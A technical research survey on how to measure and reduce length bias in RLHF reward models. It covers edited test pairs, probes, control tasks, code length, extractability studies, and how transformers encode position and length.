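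Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built test pairs like these. They sorted responses into five length bins and treated responses in the same bin as equally long. They selected 50,000 pairs from a public collection, each with a preferred response that was longer than the other and in a different bin. A language model then edited the responses. Some edits changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and repetition. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing a detail or substituting false information. This produced about 945,000 edited pairs.

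They then scored the originals and the edited versions with a reward model and counted *preference flips*, where changing only the length of one response reversed the ranking. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of its edited versions flipped, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%). These pairs were chosen because the longer response had won, so the figure will overstate the rate in preference data generally. Flips are also a coarse measure, because a lead of 0.1 points flips much more easily than a lead of 3 points, even if length adds the same amount to both. The average change in score is more informative and can be compared directly with the ideal 0.619.

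Their results also show why the same-length pairs matter. They took pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept those in which people had preferred a response at least two bins shorter. The original reward model chose that response 24.9% of the time, and a version retrained on the edited pairs chose it 49.3% of the time. The retrained model's average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference pairs, was 50.6%. Guessing would score about 50% on both tests. The retraining may have greatly reduced length bias, but a model that had stopped using length without learning to judge content would produce much the same numbers.

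*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses the average *squared* lead instead of the average lead, computed on pairs with equal content but different irrelevant features. The squared lead detects reliance on length even if a model rewards length on some prompts and penalises it on others, which could make its average lead zero. The ideal value here is 0.619², or about 0.38. Accidental differences between two versions of a response also add to the squared lead, so it makes sense to report both averages. These equal-content pairs should stay out of the training set, because training on them as ties reduces reliance on the feature and would change the correlation that the experiment is meant to hold fixed.

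### Rewriting a response changes more than its length

Researchers usually make same-content pairs by having a language model rewrite a response to a new length and keep everything else the same, but language models tend to make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text at a time and found that it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked for versions that began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed there when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, so the increase came from the corrected spelling.

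Their remedy is to rewrite every response twice. For a long response y, the estimated effect of length is

score(y made short, then made long again) − score(y made short).

Both texts have now been through the language model, so its spelling corrections appear in both and cancel out. In the test with typos, the double-rewrite estimate correctly stayed near zero, while comparing originals with single rewrites gave a false effect that grew with the share of misspelled words. On published reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the difference in average score between long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of what people call length bias may be an artefact of comparing those averages.

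The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the attribute being changed. The first assumption is especially doubtful for length. Shortening a response tends to remove details, and a language model that lengthens it again can't recover what is missing from the shortened text, so it may invent other details. A safer procedure is to list the facts that a response must state and reject any version that omits one or adds another. Kim and colleagues filtered their edits with a classifier that predicted whether the meaning had been preserved, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the pairs that were supposed to keep their meaning, which could mean either that the edits were very good or that the filter was very lenient.

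Simple padding avoids some of these problems. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them more verbosely. Reward models that score each step gave the longer versions higher scores. Duplication adds no information, but repetition is itself a fault, so a model that penalises it could appear less reliant on length than it is. Experimenters can probably do no better than to lengthen the text in several ways and check that the results agree.

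### Range of lengths and number of runs

The size of the effect also depends on which lengths the experimenter compares. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of score against length and found that scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200, with no clear relation beyond 200. A test comparing 300 tokens with 500 might therefore find no reliance in a model that relies heavily on length below 100. The relation can also reverse, as in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, where ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers on mathematics problems.

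For the main comparison, test lengths should therefore fall in the same two bands as the training data. A second test set can add lengths between and beyond the bands to show the shape of the curve. A manipulation might flatten the curve at only one end, and a single average would hide that.

Comparisons should also stay within prompts, since Bradley–Terry training constrains only the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the part of a score that length alone can account for. Over all responses in a standard set of prompts, it lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, however, the four strongest models ended up with negative correlations, and three of these were larger in absolute value than before the correction.

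With 2,000 test pairs from different prompts, a measured percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/2,000)), which is small enough to detect a 5-point change between conditions. The 300 pairs that *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses to compare rewrites with matched content would give a standard error of about 2.9 points.

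Adding test pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Two reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds, which set the initial scoring weights and the order of the data, may rely on length to different degrees. The experiment compares ways of training a model, so its sample size is the number of training runs. Suppose the length lead varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions is then about ±0.15 with five seeds per condition and about ±0.09 with ten. Using the same seeds in both conditions and comparing run by run should narrow the interval somewhat. The experimenter can estimate the actual variation with a short pilot before choosing the number of seeds.

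### Reliance can move to another cue

If length is harder to read, a reward model might use a different cue that correlates with it. Lamparth and colleagues describe a related effect in chatbot training. They trained a small language model against a published reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token, using three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. At the strongest penalty, the average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

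That experiment shows that suppressing one cue can increase the use of a correlated one without any change in the targeted measure to reveal it. It does not show a reward model's own reliance moving from one cue to another, because the published reward model stayed the same and only the chatbot changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough about other cues to rule out increased use of a correlated cue. A smaller warning comes from Fein and colleagues, who used a probe to remove length information from reward models. On a benchmark the probe had not been fitted to, the rank correlation between length and score in one model rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

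The training set above has the same problem. Suppose that the longer response has more list items in 90% of pairs, and that a manipulation makes length itself unreadable but leaves list items easy to count. The number of list items then identifies the longer response 90% of the time. According to the table, the ideal learner gives this cue a weight of 0.490, and the longer response still leads by 0.392 on average. An experimenter measuring only length would conclude that most of the reliance had survived the manipulation and would count this as evidence for description length, even though the model was no longer using length itself.

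The best protection is to balance the other cues when building the data, so that long and short responses have equal numbers of list items, headings and bold phrases. Even the number of sentences can be balanced: six sentences of 30 tokens make a long response, and six sentences of 10 tokens make a short one. Some cues will still go along with length, and the experimenter has to measure those. Lamparth and colleagues define reliance on several cues at once as the coefficients of a linear regression,

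g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where Φ is the list of cue values for a response, R is its score and E is the average over the test responses. Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes with one cue while the others stay fixed. Their basic version changes if a model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, which Bradley–Terry training allows. Regressing the difference in score on the differences in cues within each pair avoids this.

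The list of cues should include at least length, list items, other formatting, number of paragraphs, expressed confidence and sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers a similar set, with jargon and vagueness in place of confidence, and reports that preference models differ markedly from human judges on these features. Lamparth and colleagues found that sycophancy was linked to length in 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers thought they were at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. For two cues that compete directly, Hermann and colleagues' reliance score is a simpler measure than the regression. With several cues, the regression can show whether a fall in the length coefficient comes with a rise in another, such as the coefficient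 for list items. If it does, the manipulation has shifted some of the model's reliance to the other cue, and the fall in the length coefficient alone will overstate how much the preference for long responses has weakened.

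## Measuring how available length is

The experiment needs to measure how available length is, as well as reliance on it, because a change intended to hide length may leave it as available as before. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed.

### A probe for the longer response

The experimenter would:

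1. Take the language model from which reward training will start, with any change to its handling of length already in place.
2. Run each prompt and response through it and save the vector that the reward head will read, usually the last token's hidden state.
3. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and subtract the second vector from the first.
4. Train a classifier to predict from this difference whether the first response is longer.
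5. Test the classifier on pairs from prompts it has not seen.

The simplest classifier for step 4 is

P(a longer than b) = sigmoid(v·(h_a − h_b)),

where h_a and h_b are the two hidden states and v is a list of learned weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with length in place of preference. The probe can therefore read what a reward head could read if the rest of the network never changed.

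Random order ensures that a probe which always picks the first response scores 50%. The probe's pairs should also be balanced for quality, so that the better response is longer exactly half the time. In the constructed training set of 10,000 pairs, the better response is longer in 5,900, so a probe that detected quality perfectly but couldn't detect length would still identify the longer response 59% of the time.

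Published work mostly measures absolute length. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had language models summarise sentences, then trained a small network, or probe, to predict from a hidden state how many tokens the model had written so far. In Llama-2-7B, predictions from the last layer's output explained 85% to 92% of the variance in the token count, depending on the prompt. The figure reached 99% at one point in the second layer and was close to zero at one point in the first. Because the result depends heavily on where the probe is attached, it should be attached where the reward head will be.

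A probe for response length should use only differences within pairs, as reward training does. A probe that predicts absolute length well can still often misorder two responses of similar length. Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens and a probe's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30. The probe explains 99% of the variance. It correctly orders two responses that differ by 120 tokens 99.8% of the time, but only 68% of the time when they differ by 20. A probe can also do badly on absolute length even though the hidden states contain enough information to compare the two responses. This happens if the hidden state records only the total length of prompt and response, and prompts vary from 20 to 2,000 tokens. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the prompt's length and leaves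 the difference in response length.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can estimate how many tokens remain in a response. On natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. A reward head scores finished responses, so it doesn't need this estimate.

### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the hidden states it reads. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict both the random tags and the real ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one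 hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of its accuracy could have come from memorising words. They call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as a baseline for probes.

A control for response length needs random labels tied to something that recurs across pairs. Flipping a coin for every pair would make a weak control, because no probe could predict the results on new pairs. In a constructed version, the experimenter gives each word a fixed random number, and the probe has to predict which response opens with the higher-numbered word. It can succeed only by identifying the opening words and memorising their numbers.

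Another control addresses cues that correlate with length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from a hidden state whether a model will succeed at a task. Such a probe could do well using only the state's position in the text, by predicting the usual success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. For length, the experimenter could shuffle the labels among pairs with the same difference in list items. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could then use only that difference, so any advantage of the real probe would come from something else.

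*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike any real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task was substantially lower with a randomly initialised network than with a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. A manipulation could change selectivity without affecting how well the network records length, so it makes sense to report length accuracy and control accuracy separately.

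### Code length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the feature is for a probe to learn. Probes on two networks may both reach 99% accuracy, one after 200 training pairs and the other after 20,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference with code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

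In the version that is easier to compute, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a trained probe at the start, so each binary label in the first block costs 1 bit. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With n₁ labels in the first block, the total is

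code length = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden states, probe trained on earlier blocks),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block.

The following constructed example has 1,000 length labels in four blocks, for one network that records length plainly and another that does not.

| Block | Labels | Probe trained on | Bits per label, plain | Cost | Bits per label, obscure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
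| 1 | 100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 labels | 0.4 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 labels | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 labels | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 240 | | 655 |

Without the hidden states, the labels would take 1,000 bits to encode. Even with them, coin-flip labels should take about that many bits or more, and a clearly lower number would suggest that near-copies of some pairs appear in more than one block.

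Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags. On word vectors that ignore context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the random tags had the longer code in all ten. That stability matters here because the experimenter has to compare networks that may suit different probe settings.

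### Effort and information

A long code can mean that length is hard to extract or that some of the information is gone. To separate the two, the experimenter trains a final probe on plenty of pairs, say 50,000, and records its loss on new pairs. Voita and Titov treat the part of the code length above this final loss as the effort of learning the probe.

Suppose the final loss for the plain network is 0.05 bits per label. Someone who already had the trained probe could send 1,000 labels in 50 bits, so learning accounts for the other 190. The obscure network's 655 bits could arise in two ways:

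| Final loss of the obscure network's probe | Cost with the trained probe | Cost of learning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits | 50 | 605 | The same information, but much harder to extract |
| 0.5 bits | 500 | 155 | Information lost, and what remains is no harder to extract |

The experiment needs to make length harder to extract without removing information about it, because losing that information would make even an ideal learner rely less on length. The final probe should be more flexible than a linear one, which could miss length information that is still present.

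Code lengths are comparable only for the same number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) shows that if the labels are not fully predictable, the code grows without limit as the dataset grows. If the loss levels off at 0.5 bits per label, for example, every further 1,000 pairs add at least 500 bits. The paper proposes counting only the bits above a chosen target loss, which gives the area between the learning curve and that target.

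The experimenter also has to decide whether to freeze the network while the probe trains. Probing a frozen network shows how well a linear reward head can decode response length before reward training starts. But reward training normally adjusts every layer, so small changes in earlier layers may make length decodable even if it wasn't at first. Training a copy of the whole network to pick the longer response measures how quickly that happens. If a manipulation affects the frozen and unfrozen code lengths differently, the unfrozen one probably better predicts what reward training will do.

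### Whether readable cues win

The case for using code length rests largely on one study, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). It tested whether the code lengths of two competing cues predict which one a network will use. One cue always gave the correct label. The other, called spurious, accompanied it in the original training data but sometimes appeared alone in examples added later. The study measured how much of this counterevidence a network needed to stop relying on the spurious cue.

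The first experiment used an LSTM trained on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the correct cue was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples counted against the spurious cue. It kept making errors even when a large share of the examples did so if the correct cue was that the first and last numbers matched. The code lengths were 0.29 kilobits for the presence of a 1 and 398 kilobits for the match. The second figure exceeds the 200 kilobits needed to send the labels without a probe, because probes trained on the small early blocks overfitted.

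Program length cannot easily explain this difference. In Python, the spurious cue, `2 in x`, takes 48 bits and the correct cue, `x[0]==x[-1]`, takes 88. With 200 examples that contradict the spurious cue, a compressor that relied on it would need about 2,100 more bits to encode the labels than one that used the correct cue. The correct rule is only 40 bits longer, so the compressor should use it. However, the comparison favors the correct rule, because Python has a built-in test for equality that the network had to learn over 50,000 symbols.

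In the second part of the study, pretrained language models had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical artificial English sentences under three rules: agreement between subject and verb, the use of words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences with a gap where an object would normally stand. The spurious cues included particular words, tense, singular nouns and sentence length, with grammatical sentences made longer. The rules and cues formed 20 pairs. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues divided the code length of the spurious cue by that of the grammatical rule, so a high ratio meant that the rule was relatively easy to extract. They then found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to classify almost perfectly.

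The rank correlation between this ratio and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, meaning that models tended to need less evidence when the rule was easier to extract relative to the spurious cue. The correlation was weaker, at −0.50, for GPT-2, the tested model most like the networks behind current reward models. Lovering and colleagues also report correlations between the ratio and average test performance, which were 0.79 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2, so the weaker result for GPT-2 may partly reflect the choice of outcome.

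Length was the spurious cue in four of the 20 pairs. The code lengths, in bits, were:

| Grammatical rule | BERT: length | BERT: rule | GPT-2: length | GPT-2: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, simpler sentences | 28 | 443 | 23 | 614 |
| Gaps, harder sentences | 42 | 421 | 16 | 479 |
| Words that need a negative context | 78 | 300 | 214 | 240 |
| Subject–verb agreement, harder sentences | 94 | 183 | 28 | 708 |

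Length was easier to extract than the rule in every case, though the margin for GPT-2 ranged from thirtyfold to almost nothing. Other cues were sometimes easier still. In the sentences with negative contexts, BERT needed 78 bits for length but only 14 for tense and 15 for singular nouns. The availability of length evidently depends on the texts, so an experimenter can't reuse a figure from another dataset. The networks also labelled single template sentences one at a time, with all their layers trainable, and results may differ for pairs of chatbot responses.

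The ratio of the two code lengths generally predicted behaviour better than either one alone, so a reward-model experiment should measure code length for both quality and length. If a manipulation increases both code lengths by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and the availability explanation no longer clearly predicts that the reward model will rely less on length relative to quality.

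Lovering and colleagues state that they did not establish causation. Their cues differed in many ways besides extractability, including description length and sensitivity to small changes in the text. They suggest first training a model on another task to change how extractable a cue is, then training it on the task of interest. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) do something similar for length in *LARFT*, where they train language models to count the words in their own outputs. They did this to make models follow length instructions, but the same training before reward training might make length more available without changing the preference pairs.

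### The extension to reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the correct cue and for negative text otherwise. A spurious cue again accompanied the correct one. When there was no evidence against the spurious cue, average reward on prompts containing only one of the two cues was higher the easier the correct cue was to extract relative to the spurious one.

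The evidence needed followed the same order. The table shows three of the tasks, with the same ratio of code lengths as before.

| Correct cue | Spurious cue | Ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating above 5 out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

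Another task swapped the roles of the dash and the even number of spaces. The ratio rose to 5.64, and the model used the dash correctly with no counterexamples. The swap is informative because both tasks involve the same two cues, but it doesn't isolate availability, since whether a count is even also has a far higher sensitivity than whether a dash is present.

The study is limited because Cruz and colleagues discarded failed training runs, tested one pair of cues at a time, and used code lengths from the smaller GPT-2 for a larger version. More importantly for length bias, they kept the model that supplied the rewards fixed, so the experiment tested which cues a text-generating model learns from its rewards. Length bias arises earlier, when the reward model itself learns from preferences.

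Both studies used models that are now very old and small. A newer paper, *UNMASK* (2026), describes a method that automatically searches for spurious cues in text classifiers and then tests whether each cue changes the predictions. Of ten cues selected on a standard dataset of sentence pairs, only the length of the second sentence was structural. The paper reports how common each cue is, how strongly it goes with a label and how much it affects predictions, but not how easily the network can read it. No published study appears to have measured the code lengths of response length and quality before reward training and compared them with how much the trained model relies on each.

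### Usable information

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, use a measure that limits the reader instead of counting the examples it needs. Ordinary information theory gives the same value for an image and an encrypted copy of it, since anyone with the key can recover one from the other. *Usable information* counts only what a chosen family of readers can extract:

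usable information = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x).

Here z is the cue and x is the input. H_V(z) is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family V can reach without seeing x, and H_V(z | x) is the lowest it can reach after seeing x. The difference, H_V(z) − H_V(z | x), equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader. For balanced length labels and a linear reader with a final loss of 0.05 bits, the difference is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 bits. It describes the best reader in the family, however long that reader takes to learn, so it can't replace code length as a measure of effort.

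Fel and colleagues extend it to a score for a whole network by averaging the usable information for a linear reader across layers and subtracting that average from 1. The score is low for a cue that is readable from the first layers on and high for one that becomes readable only at the end. It shows how much computation a network needs before a cue becomes readable, but the average can mislead in a reward model. If length is fully readable in the first 30 of 32 layers and unreadable in the last two, its score is 1 − 30/32, or about 0.06, which marks it as very simple even though the reward head can't use it.

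### Availability from the network's gradients

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure that needs no probe. The neural tangent kernel is a table K with an entry for every two training examples, which gives the effect of a small training step on one example on the network's output for the other. Let g be the list of a cue's values, +1 or −1 for each example. Its availability is

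A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are the overall sizes of the list and the table. The value is high when g lies along the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which are the ones gradient descent learns fastest. For preference pairs, g would record which response is longer. If only the scoring weights are trained, each entry of K is the inner product of two pairs' hidden-state differences, so A measures how strongly those differences line up with length.

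This measure has the advantage that it can cover every layer at once. In small networks trained on digits with a patch in the corner, A rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, as a measure of availability should. In a pretrained image classifier, A was also higher for shortcut labels than for the true labels. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting what the network had learned.

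The main difficulty is that A also depends on how often a cue goes with the label. Lim and colleagues derive the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data fall into clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles and all clusters have the same variance σ², the eigenvalue for a cluster is

λ = σ² + π·‖μ‖²,

where π is the cluster's share of the data and ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin. Take two equally common labels, σ² = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 1. If the cue agrees with the label in 80% of examples, each of the two clusters where they agree holds 40% of the data and has an eigenvalue of 0.50. At 95% agreement, the eigenvalue is 0.575. The cue has become no easier to see, only more predictive, and the measure has mixed the two quantities that the experiment has to keep apart.

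This problem is worse when the experimenter compares length with another cue than when they compare the same cue across conditions, because in the second case the texts and labels stay the same. Computing K on a separate set of balanced pairs would reduce the problem in both cases.

### Why a probe after training misleads

Training changes how readable a cue is, which complicates probing finished reward models, though many are public and would be convenient to use. Fel and colleagues followed 10,000 features of an image classifier through 90 rounds of training. The features that mattered most to its decisions were not especially simple after the first round but were by the end, and the most important 1% became readable at earlier layers during training. If a reward model relies on length and also represents it very clearly, the reliance may have produced the clarity.

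A probe of the hidden states can also make the opposite error and miss a difference in how much two networks rely on a feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training classifiers on photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched their species. On the group of images with the lowest accuracy, ordinary training reached 68.8% and a method designed to improve accuracy on such groups reached 90.6%. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data brought these figures to 91.1% and 90%. The hidden states of the two networks therefore represented the birds about equally well, and the networks differed mainly in the weights of the last layer, which such a probe ignores. In many of the models trained on a dataset of faces, where gender was the spurious cue, gender became harder to decode during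 training.

A probe of the trained model can still help explain a surprising result. Suppose a manipulation clearly raised the code length before training, but the trained model's reliance on length stays high. The experimenter can use the probe to check whether training made length readable again, then remove the probed direction from the hidden state to test whether the scores depend on it.

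## Changing position information and padding

To make length harder to read from the last token's hidden state, the experimenter has to know how it gets there. A transformer can work out length in several ways, and a change that blocks one may not block the others.

### How length reaches the last token

Information moves between tokens only through attention. For each token, the model computes a score for that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors computed from those tokens. The causal mask excludes later tokens. The scores by themselves don't depend on word order, so nearly all models add explicit information about position.

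One method gives each position a vector of its own. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write the input to the first layer as

h_j = e_j + p_j,

where e_j is the vector for the word at position j and p_j is the vector for the position itself. GPT-3 learned its position vectors in training, while the original transformer computed them from sine and cosine waves. A model of this kind has no need to count, because the last token of a 400-token sequence carries the vector for position 400.

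Most current open models encode the distance between tokens instead. The simplest version, ALiBi, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance. In a model with eight attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), the smallest penalty is 1/256 per position, which lowers the score of a token 100 positions back by 0.39 and that of a token 400 positions back by 1.56. If the last token attends to a landmark, such as the marker that opens the response, the strength of that attention depends on the response's length. Rotary encoding, which Llama and many other models use, also makes scores depend on distance, but by rotating vectors.

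The causal mask reveals length even without any position encoding. Suppose that one attention head gives every visible token the same score s. A token at position t can see t tokens, itself included, so each of them receives the weight

e^s / (t·e^s) = 1/t.

Suppose also that the start token, which many models place before every text, supplies the value 1 and all other tokens supply 0. The weighted average over t tokens is then 1/t, or 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.0025 at 400. The next layer can convert 1/t into t. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this construction to prove that a single layer without position encodings can recover every token's absolute position. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

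This signal fades quickly. Moving from position 100 to 101 changes the weight by about 0.0001, but from 400 to 401 the change is only about 0.000006. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that using this signal to tell neighbouring positions apart takes larger and larger parameters as the text grows. Distinguishing 100 tokens from 400 is much easier.

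The content of a response also gives clues to its length. In *How Much is Left?*, the probe's estimate of length rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to revise its answer. Changing position information in any way would not remove such clues.

### Evidence that the causal mask is enough

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. The largest reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10 on held-out text, compared with 13.05 for a model with learned position vectors. The models depended on word order. When the researchers shuffled the preceding tokens, the loss on the next token rose from about 4 to about 11.

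They then trained probes to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from its hidden state. The probes did no better than guessing at the input, but position information was detectable within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes were about as accurate as those on the model with learned position vectors. The causal mask appears essential. Models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides don't have this mask, and without position encodings their perplexity was 147 instead of about 4.

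The probes became less precise later in the sequence, and all the models lost much of their position information in the final layers. Both findings matter for a reward model, whose reward head normally reads from the final layers. But reward training can adjust those layers, so they may regain the information.

The mask reveals position even in a network that has learned nothing. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors into a randomly initialised transformer and kept its weights fixed. Probes could still recover positions, and did so more accurately in deeper networks. The reason is that attention in such a network is nearly uniform, so its output at position m is an average of about m unrelated vectors. The variance of that output is roughly

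d²σ⁴ / m,

where d is the width of the network and σ is the standard deviation of its initial weights. The variance at position 400 is therefore a quarter of the variance at position 100. In a trained model, the lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, but the higher layers departed from it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) describes another signal, the similarity between tokens' hidden states. Neighbouring tokens average nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their hidden states are similar. The nearer of two earlier tokens was more similar to the current token about 50% of the time in the input vectors, and generally above 80% of the time after one layer of attention. In trained models, similarity was a better guide to token order than variance was. Most of these models had about 10 million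 parameters and were trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, so the two signals may compare differently in a large language model.

The mask has limits as a source of position information. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) note in *StableMask* that if all the input vectors are identical, their weighted average is the same vector however many there are. Relative encodings don't help, because they change only the weights. The construction with weight 1/t works because the start token differs from the rest. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal models without position encodings learned to favour the beginning of a sequence when the training data rewarded it, but failed to learn the same preference for the end. The paper concludes that the mask adds a bias towards early positions but is not a full position encoding. This casts doubt on how trained models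 use the mask, but doesn't contradict the finding that probes can recover position from their hidden states.

Rotary models also carry absolute position, although their encoding represents only the distances between tokens. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found attention patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B that distance alone could not produce. The attention scores deviated by up to about 1 in either direction, on a typical range of −10 to 10. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traced such patterns to the causal mask and to position-dependent content in the hidden states. Some of that content comes from the first token, whose hidden state is the same in every text that opens with the same start token. The effect was concentrated in the first few tokens and small beyond the first 25.

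Attention scores may therefore differ little between a response of 100 tokens and one of 400. But Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores, and a hidden state can record length even when those scores barely change. For example, Moon and colleagues decoded the token count from Llama-2-7B, which uses rotary position embeddings.

Switching off the rotary encoding does not hide position either. When Ruscio and colleagues disabled it in trained models, attention's dependence on absolute position grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2.

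### Random offsets

In a model with position vectors, the simplest manipulation is to add a random number, the *position offset*, to the position index of every token in the prompt and response. The words and labels stay the same. If the prompt has p tokens, the response has n tokens and the offset is o, the last token's index is p + n + o.

The experimenter has to draw the offset separately for each response. If both responses in a pair share an offset, their final indices differ by

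(p + n_a + o) − (p + n_b + o) = n_a − n_b,

which is the same difference as without an offset. With separate offsets, the difference is n_a − n_b + o_a − o_b, and the offsets usually outweigh the lengths.

A constructed case shows by how much. Let response lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and let the offset take each of 2,048 values with equal probability. The variance of length is 150² = 22,500, and the variance of the offset is (2,048² − 1)/12, or about 349,525. Since the two are independent, their variances add. For a given prompt, length therefore explains

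22,500 / (22,500 + 349,525) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%, of the variance in the final index. For two responses whose lengths differ by d tokens, the longer one has the higher final index with probability

1 − ½(1 − d/2,048)².

With responses of 100 and 400 tokens, this comes to about 64%, compared with 100% without offsets.

A random offset makes the final token's index a noisy measure of length, but a network can still recover the exact number of tokens by using the first token's index to remove the offset. A sound manipulation has to preserve the length information in this way. The offset does not change the causal mask, because the weight 1/t depends on how many tokens are visible, whatever their indices. If the language model already gets length mainly from the mask, random offsets may barely affect the availability of length.

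Learned position vectors also limit the range of offsets, because the model has no vectors for positions beyond its fixed window. With a window of 1,024 positions and sequences of up to 400 tokens, only 625 offsets are possible. Their variance is about 32,550, so length would explain 41% of the variance in the final index. The experimenter therefore needs a model that has a longer window or computes its position vectors from a formula.

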